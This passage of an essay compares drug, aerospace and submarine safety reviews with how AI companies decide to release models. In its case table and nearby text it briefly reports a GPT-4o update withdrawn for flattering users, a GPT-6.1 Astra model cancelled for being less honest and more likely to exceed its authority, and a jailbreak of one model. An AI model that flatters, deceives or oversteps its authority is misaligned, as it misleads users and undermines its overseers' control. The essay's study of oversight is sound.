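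Richardson-Merrell never marketed thalidomide in the United States. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* gives an estimate of 17 affected children born there, compared with more than 10,000 in 46 countries. Some of the American mothers had obtained the drug abroad, and many American doctors had handed out samples of it without approval. Kelsey could block sales but not the samples, much as the joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety board apparently could not block Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India.

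In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to wait for the FDA's approval, however long the review took. The new law also required substantial evidence that a drug worked, according to FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. The requirement to wait would have stopped thalidomide even with a less stubborn reviewer than Kelsey, but the evidence requirement probably would not have, because thalidomide was an effective sedative.

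### The deadlines of 1992

By the 1970s critics were complaining that the FDA took too long to approve drugs. Congress responded in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay fees for reviews and the FDA promises to decide nine out of ten applications by a deadline. The deadline is six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments. For most others it was 12 months until 1997 and ten months afterwards. A drug can't go on sale just because the FDA misses its deadline, but the agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed too many.

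*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) argues that review deadlines put the FDA under pressure to decide in time. A launch date puts much the same pressure on an AI company's reviewers. Once a deadline has passed, the FDA has much less reason to hurry, because a late decision doesn't count towards its target.

Researchers studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 and estimated the chance that a drug still under review would win approval in a given month. For priority drugs after 1992, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before 1992 there was no such peak. Approvals of other drugs bunched in the twelfth month, then in the tenth after Congress moved the deadline. This is strong evidence that deadlines affect the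 timing of the FDA's decisions.

It is harder to show that deadlines make the decisions worse. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study in the New England Journal of Medicine that compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label.

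The FDA said it could not replicate Carpenter's numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, objected that the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter then corrected his figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety* reports both the original and corrected figures.

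| Drugs with a severe safety problem | Approved near the deadline | Approved at other times | Odds ratio, calculated from the percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, March 2008 | 14% | 3% | About 5 |
| Corrected figures, July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs | About 3.4 |

The odds of a problem are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the odds ratio compares the odds in the two groups. The correction weakened the link but did not remove it. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had also "missed a whole bunch", and he published his raw data. The two sides also disagreed about which approvals were last-minute; in his corrected figures, only 28% of the drugs were approved near a deadline.

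The results also depended on very few drugs. The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 problem drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If another check had removed four from the first group and added four to the second, the rates would have been 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In a 2012 paper, Carpenter and colleagues examined 337 drugs and controlled for the disease, the year, the novelty of the treatment and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. They also had more safety alerts. Companies discontinued particular doses or forms of these drugs somewhat more often, but that difference was not statistically significant.

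Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had responded to the 2008 study, disputed the new one with two colleagues, Schick and Lanthier, in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argued that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. With their own data and additional controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link. The FDA had an interest in that result, but the small numbers make the criticism plausible.

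### The rush in December

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, looked for hurried decisions on dates with no formal importance. They used thousands of approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December had 15% of the American approvals and 21% of the others, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year.

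American approvals were also about 45% more common in the last third of a month than in either of the other thirds. Only American approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and approvals in the Asian countries rose before the Lunar New Year. Formal targets can't easily explain these patterns, since the FDA's financial year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues suggest that officials want to finish pending work before a new month, a new year or a holiday.

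They then counted the adverse effects that doctors, patients and companies later reported, comparing drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports in both the United States and Europe, though the American result just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Drugs approved at the end of a month had about 24% more reports in the United States and 8% more in Europe. Each December drug also had about 10% more reports when December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher.

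The American difference remained after the researchers adjusted for market size, which matters because drugs taken by more people produce more reports. Drugs approved in December were also no more chemically novel than others. To check whether companies had timed their weakest applications for when reviewers were busiest, the researchers looked at drugs with December deadlines, regardless of when they were approved, and found them no more dangerous than other drugs.

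A rough calculation shows what the difference might cost. The United States and the European Union approve about 77 drugs each December, and a comparable drug from another month has about 1,200 reports. An extra 20% makes roughly 18,500 reports, and about 7.6% of American reports involve a death:

77 × 1,200 × 20% × 7.6% ≈ 1,400 deaths a year

Under other assumptions, the figure rises to 9,000. Both numbers are uncertain because a report of a death does not prove that the drug caused it, and because the calculation assumes that an unhurried review would have prevented all the extra harm.

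Hurried officials could finish their reviews by rejecting drugs too, but Cohen and colleagues think they lean towards approval because it counts as visible output. A rejection also angers the company and often patients, whereas few people are ready to campaign against an approval.

### What these comparisons can prove

Drugs were not randomly assigned to early or late decisions, so a third factor could explain both the timing and the harm. A drug that raises a difficult safety question takes longer to review, so it is more likely to be undecided when the deadline approaches. It is also more likely to injure people later, even if its reviewers do not rush.

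Two facts count against this explanation. If difficulty were the whole cause, drugs approved after the deadline should have had the most problems, because they took even longer. But Carpenter's comparison group included those drugs and still had fewer problems than the near-deadline drugs. Carpenter and colleagues also compared the near-deadline drugs with drugs that took about as long to approve before 1992, when there was no deadline, and got similar results. Neither fact rules out the possibility that the FDA pushes the most eagerly awaited drugs through on time and that these are also the riskiest.

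The December study avoids some of these weaknesses because there is no obvious reason why reviews of difficult drugs would tend to finish in December. It has other weaknesses, including its reliance on voluntary reports and its lack of data on rejected drugs. It therefore can't distinguish between approving a drug that should have been rejected and approving a good drug with the wrong dose or too weak a warning. The first mistake calls for stricter approval decisions, but a few more days' work on the label might fix the second. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that labels and risk-management plans suffer most, because reviewers settle them last.

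The studies make it likely that rushing reviews does some harm, but they do not establish how much. An agency could measure the harm by randomly assigning comparable applications deadlines of eight or twelve months and following the drugs for several years. But an average effect would not show whether any one decision was wrong, so it could not settle whether OpenAI's single week of final tests for GPT-4o was too short.

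Cohen and colleagues propose two inexpensive remedies. A regulator could limit each month's approvals to twice the average of the previous 11 months, or it could hold drugs approved just before a holiday for a second look in January. An AI company could adopt the second rule by rechecking any model approved in the week before a big conference.

### What faster review gained

Patients also suffer while they wait for a good drug. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated that the economic value of faster access under the 1992 law was equivalent to between 180,000 and 310,000 life-years. They estimated that drugs submitted under the law and later withdrawn for safety reasons cost about 56,000 life-years, which they called an extreme upper bound. On these figures, faster review did at least three times as much good as harm.

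Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) devised their own method in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* because there was no agreed way to judge the agency's record. Their estimate of the gain from faster review is an economic value expressed in life-years, not a count of patients who survived. Their upper bound on harm, 56,000 life-years, is also less secure than it sounds. If Vioxx alone killed 40,000 people, the low end of one published estimate, its victims would have reached that bound by losing an average of only about 17 months each. But a slower review might also have approved Vioxx, in which case its harm should not count against speed.

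The estimate supports faster review in general, but not a rush in the final weeks. The law gave the FDA both deadlines and money, and its drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. With more reviewers, the agency can finish sooner without skipping any work. Even if regulators are too cautious overall, that is little reason for them to be less cautious only in December.

The FDA has since promised some companies much shorter reviews. Reviews under its national priority voucher programme should take one or two months. The FDA announced the first nine recipients in October 2025. Congressman Jake Auchincloss complained to the FDA's commissioner that the agency had not explained who chose the recipients or how.

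### Elevidys

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that destroys the muscles and mainly affects boys. Patients lack a working form of the protein dystrophin. Most eventually need a wheelchair, and half die by about age 41 even with the best care. Elevidys, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, uses a virus to deliver a gene for a shortened version of dystrophin.

Sarepta first sought approval in 2023. Its only completed placebo-controlled trial, in 41 boys, had shown no overall benefit, and the FDA's clinical, pharmacology and statistical reviewers did not recommend approval. An outside advisory committee voted 8 to 6 in favour after families showed videos of boys who seemed to have improved. Some members who voted yes were still worried about the strength of the evidence.

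Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, made the final decision. In a *Center Director Decisional Memo* from June 2023, he accepted most of the reviewers' analysis but disagreed about boys aged four and five. On a 34-point scale of movement, treated boys of that age gained 4.3 points, compared with 1.9 for those given a placebo. The researchers had not planned to test this age group separately. Marks acknowledged that the result might not be sufficient by itself, but boys with more of the new protein had also tended to do better.

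He gave Elevidys accelerated approval for this age group only. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug has an effect, in this case on the protein, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in another trial. Marks argued that when a disease is severe, irreversible and poorly treated, the FDA can accept a greater risk of approving a drug that does not work. He left out older boys partly because the virus provokes antibodies that could prevent them from receiving a better gene therapy later.

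The confirmatory trial followed 125 boys aged four to seven for a year. The table shows the difference between Elevidys and placebo. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the therapy did nothing.

| Measure | All boys | Ages 4 to 5 | Ages 6 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement scale, the main measure | 0.65 points better (p = 0.24) | 1.32 points better (p = 0.09) | 0.06 points better |
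| Rising from the floor | 0.64 seconds faster (p = 0.003) | 0.50 seconds faster (p = 0.02) | 0.78 seconds faster (p = 0.03) |
| Walking or running 10 metres | 0.42 seconds faster (p = 0.005) | 0.33 seconds faster (p = 0.03) | 0.52 seconds faster (p = 0.04) |

Elevidys failed on the main measure. In boys of the same age, the advantage that had persuaded Marks in 2023 shrank from 2.4 points to 1.3. This often happens when researchers pick out a promising group after seeing the results. Boys aged six and seven gained almost nothing on that scale.

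The FDA's reviewers concluded that the data did not provide substantial evidence that Elevidys worked in patients of any age who could walk, according to MedCity News. They also opposed extending its approval to patients who could not. Public Citizen, a consumer group, was disturbed to read in the FDA's clinical review that Marks had overridden them.

Marks gave his reasons in a second *Center Director Decisional Memo* in June 2024. He relied on the timed tests. Two of them, rising from the floor and climbing stairs, had been the main measure for other approved Duchenne drugs. He also argued that a virus can reach only part of a child's muscle, so a partial effect was to be expected and might still determine whether a boy could climb stairs. He granted full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not.

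His argument has some force. A company that tests enough measures will eventually get a good result by luck. With ten independent tests of a useless drug, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 40%. But p-values of 0.003 and 0.005 are harder to attribute to luck, and both timed tests favoured Elevidys in both age groups. The memo gives the improvement in the speed of rising from the floor as 0.4, but its confidence interval is 0.02 to 0.07, so the correct figure is probably 0.04. This still exceeds the 0.023 that Marks cited as the smallest meaningful change, but by much less than 0.4 would.

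The evidence was weakest for patients who could not walk. Sarepta had protein measurements from eight of them and results on arm movement from six, with no placebo group. None of those six had a serious adverse event, but a complication that affects one patient in 20 would be absent from a group of six about 74% of the time. Marks acknowledged that safety data for these patients were limited.

Two of the overruled officials, Fashoyin-Aje and Verdun, said they would have recommended another trial, but that Marks's approval had made one "infeasible" (Advisory Board, 2024). Few parents would accept a 50% chance of a placebo when their son could have the treatment. A separate trial in patients who could not walk was already under way.

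In 2025 two teenagers who could not walk died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. Sarepta temporarily suspended the therapy for such patients after the second death, according to a 17 June 2025 update to The Medical Letter (2024). In July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments, then allowed it to resume supplying patients who could walk. In November the agency withdrew the approval for patients who could not walk and added a black-box warning about liver damage. Marks had left the FDA by then, so different officials reopened his decision.

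Marks and the reviewers had disagreed about whether Elevidys works but agreed about its safety, and neither had predicted fatal liver failure. The deaths therefore do not show that the reviewers were right about the benefit. But a doubtful benefit makes any serious risk harder to justify, and the deaths occurred in the group for which the FDA had the least evidence. If the FDA had waited for the trial in that group, far fewer of these patients would have received the drug before the danger became clear.

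Elevidys is still sold for patients aged four and over who can walk. Fidler (2026), in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*, reported in July that Elevidys sales were declining and competitors were emerging. If a competitor's gene therapy works better, some boys who received Elevidys may be unable to take it because of the antibodies that Marks warned about in 2023.

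The public can examine this dispute in detail because the FDA published both the reviewers' objections and Marks's answers. OpenAI does not promise to publish comparable records from its Safety Advisory Group.

### Aduhelm

Senior FDA officials also overruled staff in 2021, when the agency approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. Biogen had stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an early analysis predicted that they would fail. Later data showed that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined about 22% more slowly than those on placebo, but the other trial still showed no benefit.

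The FDA's neurology office found the positive trial of Aduhelm persuasive, but the agency's statisticians did not. In November 2020 the FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether that trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain.

The FDA granted the drug accelerated approval the following June, although it had not asked the advisers to consider that route. Accelerated approval requires an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aduhelm clearly removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and Patrizia Cavazzoni, the director of the FDA's drug centre, said this met the test. She argued that people with a fatal disease and few treatments were willing to accept some uncertainty. Three of the advisers resigned in protest.

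Cavazzoni's reasoning looks better now, because Leqembi, another drug that removes amyloid, later slowed decline by about 27% in a large trial. But that result doesn't explain why one of Aduhelm's own trials failed, and many patients on the high dose of Aduhelm had swelling or small bleeds in the brain.

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, could not revoke the approval, but in April 2022 it limited coverage of Aduhelm to patients in clinical trials. Few others took the drug. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling Aduhelm, and said the decision had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness. It also ended the trial that was supposed to confirm the benefit, so nobody is likely to learn whether the drug helped the people who took it.

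## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of these cases, somebody recognised or suspected the problem in time to act. The cases differ more in whether that person could stop the release.

| Case | Who could say no | What they knew | Deadline or incentive | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety board, on paper | The board had reportedly not cleared the test | Microsoft's plans for Bing | Microsoft, reportedly | A public test without clearance |
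| Bard, 2023 | Google's senior leaders | Possibly not that two reviewers had advised against launch | ChatGPT's success | Senior leaders | A limited launch, labelled an experiment |
| Meta's chatbot rules | Legal, policy and engineering staff | The rules allowed romantic chats with children | More use of the chatbots | The same staff | Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked |
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | OpenAI's leaders | Results from a week of final tests | A launch date already chosen | OpenAI's leaders | Launch on time, later lawsuits |
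| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI | Good scores, a few uneasy testers | Users liked it | OpenAI, nobody named | Withdrawal within days |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's chief executive and board | Critical hacking ability, weaker monitoring | Rivalry with Anthropic | OpenAI's leadership | A staged release with limits |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's chief executive and board | Less honest, more likely to exceed its authority | A launch planned for October | OpenAI | Cancellation |
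| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic's executives | A large jump in ability | Sales it would give up | Anthropic | Access for selected defenders only |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Anthropic, then the US government | A jailbreak found at Amazon | National security; political motive unproven | Commerce Department | 19 days offline |
| Challenger, 1986 | Thiokol and NASA's launch officials | Thiokol knew of the danger from cold, the top officials did not | NASA's schedule, Thiokol's contract | Thiokol's managers, then NASA | Seven deaths |
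| Boeing 737 MAX | The FAA | Much less than Boeing's staff | Competition from Airbus, cost of pilot training | The FAA, relying heavily on Boeing employees | 346 deaths |
| Vioxx | Merck and the FDA | Five times as many heart attacks as on naproxen | $2.5 billion a year in sales | Merck, under FDA oversight | Four more years on sale |
| Thalidomide, 1960 | Frances Kelsey at the FDA | The evidence of safety was poor | A 60-day limit | Kelsey | No US approval |
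| Elevidys, 2023 and 2024 | Peter Marks at the FDA | Both trials missed their main goal | A fatal disease, hopeful families | Marks | Approval, two deaths, then a narrower approval |
| Aduhelm, 2021 | Senior FDA officials | One good trial, one failed trial | Patients with few treatments | Senior FDA officials | Little use, then the end of sales |

The officials who could have grounded Challenger or the 737 MAX did not have the facts, so passing on the engineers' doubts might have been enough to stop the flights. That would not have helped with Vioxx, because Merck and the FDA both had the trial results in 2000. OpenAI had plenty of test results before the GPT-4o update in 2025, but nobody had tested for flattery.

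### How the pressure acted

Pressure shortened the final tests of GPT-4o in 2024. Anonymous critics and a tester who defended the work agreed that time was short. Deadlines also changed when FDA officials approved drugs, according to statistics on more than a thousand drugs. Researchers still disagree about whether the hurried approvals were more dangerous.

In other cases, pressure changed what decision-makers read. Boeing's minutes record a plan to play down MCAS, and Merck's documents contain two different counts of deaths. The evidence about the edited Bard evaluation is weaker because it comes from two unnamed people.

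A warning can also get lost without anyone meaning to hide it. In January 2003 a piece of foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers estimated the damage with software designed for objects about 400 times smaller. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the engineers' warning about the mismatch was at the bottom of a crowded slide, and staff cut a 40-minute briefing to three minutes for the managers in charge. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing its seven astronauts.

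Columbia's managers had also refused the engineers' request for photographs of the wing in orbit, so the engineers had to prove the danger without evidence that might have shown it. The board concluded that NASA had inverted the burden of proof. Thiokol's engineers had also been asked to prove danger in 1986, and some NASA staff felt the same pressure in 2024, during the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that they thought NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. This is the best-documented form of pressure, because official investigators recorded it three times at one agency over 38 years. The FAA's caution about grounding the 737 MAX followed the same pattern.

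Microsoft's test in India is the clearest case of a company bypassing a review panel. The evidence comes from a former OpenAI employee's sworn testimony and a magazine investigation. The panel's records are not public.

Senior officials clearly overruled FDA reviewers on Elevidys and Aduhelm, since the agency published the disagreements. But these cases are weak evidence of pressure, because a director can disagree with his staff for scientific reasons, and Marks explained his reasons at length.

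Vioxx stayed on sale and the 737 MAX kept flying after serious warnings. Trial data and a congressional inquiry show what the companies and regulators knew at the time. Their motives are less certain, because withdrawing a useful drug or grounding a fleet also hurts the public.

Meta's chatbot rules don't fit any of these patterns, because the reviewers approved them and are not known to have been bypassed or overruled. If commercial pressure mattered, it probably influenced the reviewers' judgment.

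The record is generally weaker for the AI cases than for the older ones. The Rogers Commission could question most of the people involved in the Challenger launch, but no comparable inquiry has examined an AI release. Most of what outsiders know comes from company statements, lawsuits and unnamed employees.

### The trouble with studying disasters

People investigate disasters much more often than safe launches. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers looked only at flights with damaged O-rings and missed the effect of temperature. Anyone who studies only releases that went wrong risks the same kind of mistake.

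Suppose reviewers object to 20 of 100 launches and all 100 go ahead. Four of those 20 launches end in disaster, as does one of the other 80. The warnings were valuable, because the risk was 20% after an objection and about 1% otherwise, even though 16 of the 20 launches that reviewers opposed went well. An investigator who looks only at the five disasters can't work out either rate. They will find an ignored warning in four of the five and may conclude that overruling reviewers nearly always ends in disaster.

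Near misses could help correct this bias if organisations recorded them. As Starliner approached the International Space Station in June 2024, five thrusters failed and the crew temporarily lost full control. NASA did not at first classify the flight as a mishap. NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that concern for the programme's reputation influenced this decision, and that the programme initially investigated itself. NASA gave the flight its most serious mishap classification only in February 2026. Its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel now wants NASA to require prompt declarations of mishaps and close calls.

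Cancelled AI releases are even harder to count. OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra the same day a newspaper reported it, and Anthropic itself told the public about its unreleased 2022 model. If companies quietly cancel ten models for each one they announce, their reviews work much better than these cases suggest, but if they cancel almost none, GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare exception.

Hindsight is a separate problem, because once people know which warning was right, they easily forget the many others they had to weigh at the time. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years before Columbia, and the investigators called it a weak signal compared with problems in the engines and boosters.

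Documents written before the outcome are therefore more useful than later memories, which hindsight can distort. In 2002, the year before the Columbia accident, a task force supported by RAND warned that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the power to halt a critical part of a mission.

### Where AI differs

An AI company can withdraw a hosted model faster than Boeing could ground an airliner or Merck could recover pills from people's homes. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day. This makes a limited release of a hosted model less risky than the first sale of a drug, provided that someone is watching for harm and has the authority to act. But withdrawing a model doesn't undo harm it has already caused, for example if it has helped a criminal steal hospital records.

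Publishing a model's weights is the least reversible of these releases, because nobody can recall them. The FDA could still stop new patients from receiving Elevidys after approving it.

AI also has no equivalent of the standard drug trial. Elevidys's researchers chose their main measure in advance, so the therapy's failure on it was clear, even though Marks found other results persuasive. AI companies largely choose their own tests and decide what counts as failure. Newman and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks differ in scope, classify risks differently and often explain their methods poorly. They want outside institutions to help set the limits as well as run tests, and they proposed thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including weapons, deception and discrimination.

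A common standard would make it harder for a company to pick tests that make its models look good, but it would be difficult to keep up to date. A drug stays the same chemical throughout a three-year trial, while an AI company may release several new models in that time. A test designed for chatbots may also reveal little about agents that work alone for days.

Another difference is that an unreleased model can do harm through internal use, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, whereas an unapproved drug does none while it is locked away. Stix and colleagues warn that companies may increasingly keep their best models to themselves, because using them to automate research could widen their lead over rivals.

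Rules for dangerous pathogens and new chemicals may therefore be a better guide than rules for selling drugs, because they also restrict who may handle a substance in the laboratory. Stix and colleagues also reviewed more than 20 AI laws and proposals in the United States and Europe. They found that most uses of the word "deploy" could be read to cover internal use, and that some definitions included it explicitly.

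### Independent technical authority at NASA

NASA has tried twice to give safety staff more independence. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office in July 1986 but did not give its head that authority, and safety staff elsewhere still depended on other programmes and NASA centres for money. In 1990 government auditors concluded that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organisation. After foam hit Columbia in 2003, the safety staff in the relevant meetings were largely silent.

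The Columbia investigators wanted a technical authority that would set engineering requirements and decide on any exceptions to them. According to Troxell's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Synopsis*, this authority was to have no responsibility for schedule or cost. A manager who was behind schedule on a launch could then no longer waive a safety rule to catch up.

NASA gave this power to named experts. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reports that 44 people held it by that spring, and that even the most junior employee could reach the official in charge with at most two complaints. In 2006 NASA began moving the authority into its ordinary engineering departments. The engineers still did not report to programme managers on these matters, but they were closer to the work than the separate experts had been.

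The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew. That is weak evidence for the reform, because NASA had lost two shuttles in the previous 113 flights. Even at that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 68%. NASA had also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and learned to inspect the shuttle in orbit, which probably reduced the risk regardless of who approved the launches.

A review team first proposed narrowing the authority's scope, but in 2018 senior managers kept both the scope and the separate funding, according to NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018). They also ordered a clearer route for dissenting opinions to reach the top.

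The Starliner mission tested that route six years later. Its two astronauts were supposed to spend about eight days in space, but after the thrusters failed, NASA had to decide whether they should return in the same capsule. The investigators, quoted in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026), found that leaders of NASA's Commercial Crew Program and Boeing had seemed ready to accept the risk early on. The technical authorities felt ignored until more senior officials stepped in to make sure staff analysed more data.

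NASA then brought the capsule home empty in September 2024. Another thruster failed on the way, leaving no backup for one direction of control. The astronauts returned safely in a SpaceX capsule the following March. In response to the investigation, Boeing said it had made substantial progress on the technical faults and significant changes to its culture.

The final decision was cautious, and events supported it. But formal independence had not been enough to make managers listen. One interviewee compared opposing the managers' position to "pushing a rock uphill". The authority also requires paying separate staff, and it can prolong an argument while a crew waits in orbit.

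The equivalent at an AI company would be a safety group that sets the required tests and alone decides whether a model may skip one. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has less power because it only advises.

### Internal audit

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is a longer test of regular audits. It began after the submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board. According to testimony to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), inspectors had checked 145 of the Thresher's roughly 3,000 brazed pipe joints not long before it sank, but only on condition that this did not delay the vessel. About 14% of those checked were below standard, which suggests that more than 400 joints were defective in total. The Navy believes that at least one failed.

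Under SUBSAFE, one office sets the technical requirements, another manages the submarines' cost and schedule, and a third audits the work. Auditors examine each new submarine before its sea trials and periodically check the organisations that do the work, including the Navy's headquarters. They need documents to prove that each critical part meets the requirements, so even a perfect weld can't count towards certification if the welder left no record of it.

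The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, which SUBSAFE had not certified. At the old rate it would have lost about 13. Better designs and training must explain some of the difference, but the improvement is too large to dismiss as evidence that SUBSAFE helped.

In the mid-1980s, audits also found lapses in the programme itself. A senior review group then found that past success had made people complacent and that some treated requirements as goals. A company that audits its release reviews only after an accident would miss this kind of gradual decline.

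SUBSAFE requires years of record-keeping and staff who do nothing but check the work. At first, the Navy also limited how deep each submarine could dive until it passed certification. An AI company could copy this by restricting which tools a model could use until auditors had seen evidence for every safeguard. SUBSAFE's narrow scope, which makes it manageable, would be harder to copy. The programme covers only whether a submarine can keep water out and return to the surface, while a general-purpose model can cause harm in far more ways.

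Unlike an AI company, the Navy is under no pressure to sell a product before a rival does. Auditors who work for an AI company would need protection from the executives whose launches they might delay.

### Recorded dissent

NASA (2013) also traces its formal protection for dissenting opinions to the Columbia investigation. This protection had an important test in June 2006, as NASA prepared to launch the shuttle Discovery. Engineers worried that foam could break off from small ramps on the fuel tank and strike the shuttle. NASA rated the danger "probable/catastrophic", an unacceptable risk.

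Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, and Chris Scolese, its chief engineer, both refused to approve the launch. Each wrote by hand on the readiness certificate that he was "no-go", according to *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006). They added that they would not appeal, because the astronauts could wait on the space station for a rescue if the shuttle was damaged. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, heard their arguments and accepted the risk, partly because NASA had to finish the station before the shuttle's planned retirement in 2010.

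As with the Challenger launch, NASA flew despite experts' objections and under a deadline. But this time the decision-maker knew about the objections, the objectors knew his reasons, and the public learned about both before the launch. The Los Angeles Times article *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* called the decision unprecedented.

Discovery returned safely, but one flight could hardly show who was right. "Probable" described the risk over about 100 flights. If it meant an even chance of disaster over that many, the risk was only about 0.7% per flight but about 11% over the 17 or so flights that remained.

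Recording dissent takes only a few hours and some embarrassment. It would probably have changed more at Google, where Gennai allegedly removed the reviewers' advice against launching Bard, than at the FDA, where Marks knew what his reviewers thought. However, a manager may treat a signed objection as a formality and launch anyway. The US Navy's nuclear reactor programme goes further by making its managers responsible for examining a decision critically themselves if nobody offers a minority opinion.

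### Whistleblowers and pay

Boeing's experience shows why a channel for complaints is not enough. In the company's 2016 survey, almost a third of respondents worried about the consequences of using such a channel. Eight years later, after two crashes and a criminal charge, an expert panel found that the employees who checked Boeing's aircraft still questioned whether they could raise problems without retaliation (Koenig, 2024, *Boeing safety ‘disconnect’ ripped in scathing report*).

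NASA had an anonymous reporting system before Columbia too, yet dissent rarely reached senior managers. Engineers emailed one another about their worries over the foam, but none of those emails reached the team managing the flight. An anonymous report might have got further, but only if someone had read it during the 16-day mission.

Whistleblowers have done more to reveal failures than to prevent them. One gave Congress Boeing's survey, for example, but only after the aircraft had crashed. Legal protection is still worthwhile, because without it employees have little reason to risk their careers. Its drawbacks include time spent on mistaken complaints and, at an AI company, some danger of exposing secrets about security or weapons. Complaints made before a release would be more useful if they went to someone who could delay the launch while investigating them.

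There is less evidence about pay. Nobody has shown that the stock options Boeing gave the 737 MAX's chief engineer affected his decisions. None of the organisations in these cases is known to have stopped tying managers' pay to launch dates and compared the results.

The Starliner case suggests that such a change would help only a little. Witnesses told investigators they believed the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. In the five years before the crewed flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a scheduled launch. Even without a bonus, a manager in that position would feel pressure to fly, because years of work and their reputation would depend on the launch.

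A company would still lose little by no longer tying safety staff's pay to launch dates, though it would have one less way to reward punctual work. The source of their budget probably matters more. NASA's safety offices were weak partly because they drew money from the programmes they checked. If the head of product pays for an AI company's red-teaming, a budget cut can shorten the tests without anyone overruling a tester.

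### A veto outside the product line

The Columbia investigators cited a comparison between US Air Force and commercial launches in favour of outside checks. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre free from schedule and cost pressure, reviews Air Force launches from the design stage onwards and certifies in writing that each rocket is ready. The failure rate for these launches was 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones.

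In 100 launches, that is the difference between about three failures and 15. Some of the difference may have other causes. For example, the Air Force could have chosen more reliable rockets or paid for more testing. It would be fairer to compare the same type of rocket with and without the outside review. The investigators also chose examples for their good safety records, so they may have overlooked independent reviewers who achieved little.

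In 2002, the task force supported by RAND proposed something similar for the shuttle. NASA, its contractor and an independent safety group would each hold one of three "keys", and a launch would need all three. At Thiokol, the managers who withdrew the engineers' objection also had to keep NASA's business. An independent group with the third key could have kept the objection in force if it had been included in the call.

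Frances Kelsey's case shows that an outside veto can work even when the reviewer does not yet know the danger. But the FDA's long reviews before 1992 delayed useful drugs as well as harmful ones, and the agency needed many more staff to speed them up. A reviewer of AI models with a veto but too few staff would likewise have to choose between delaying good models and approving models it had barely tested.

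This kind of expertise is expensive. In 2003, the Aerospace Corporation employed about 3,200 people and was the equivalent of a $500 million business, though it did much more than certify launches. That is more than 30 times CAISI's present budget.
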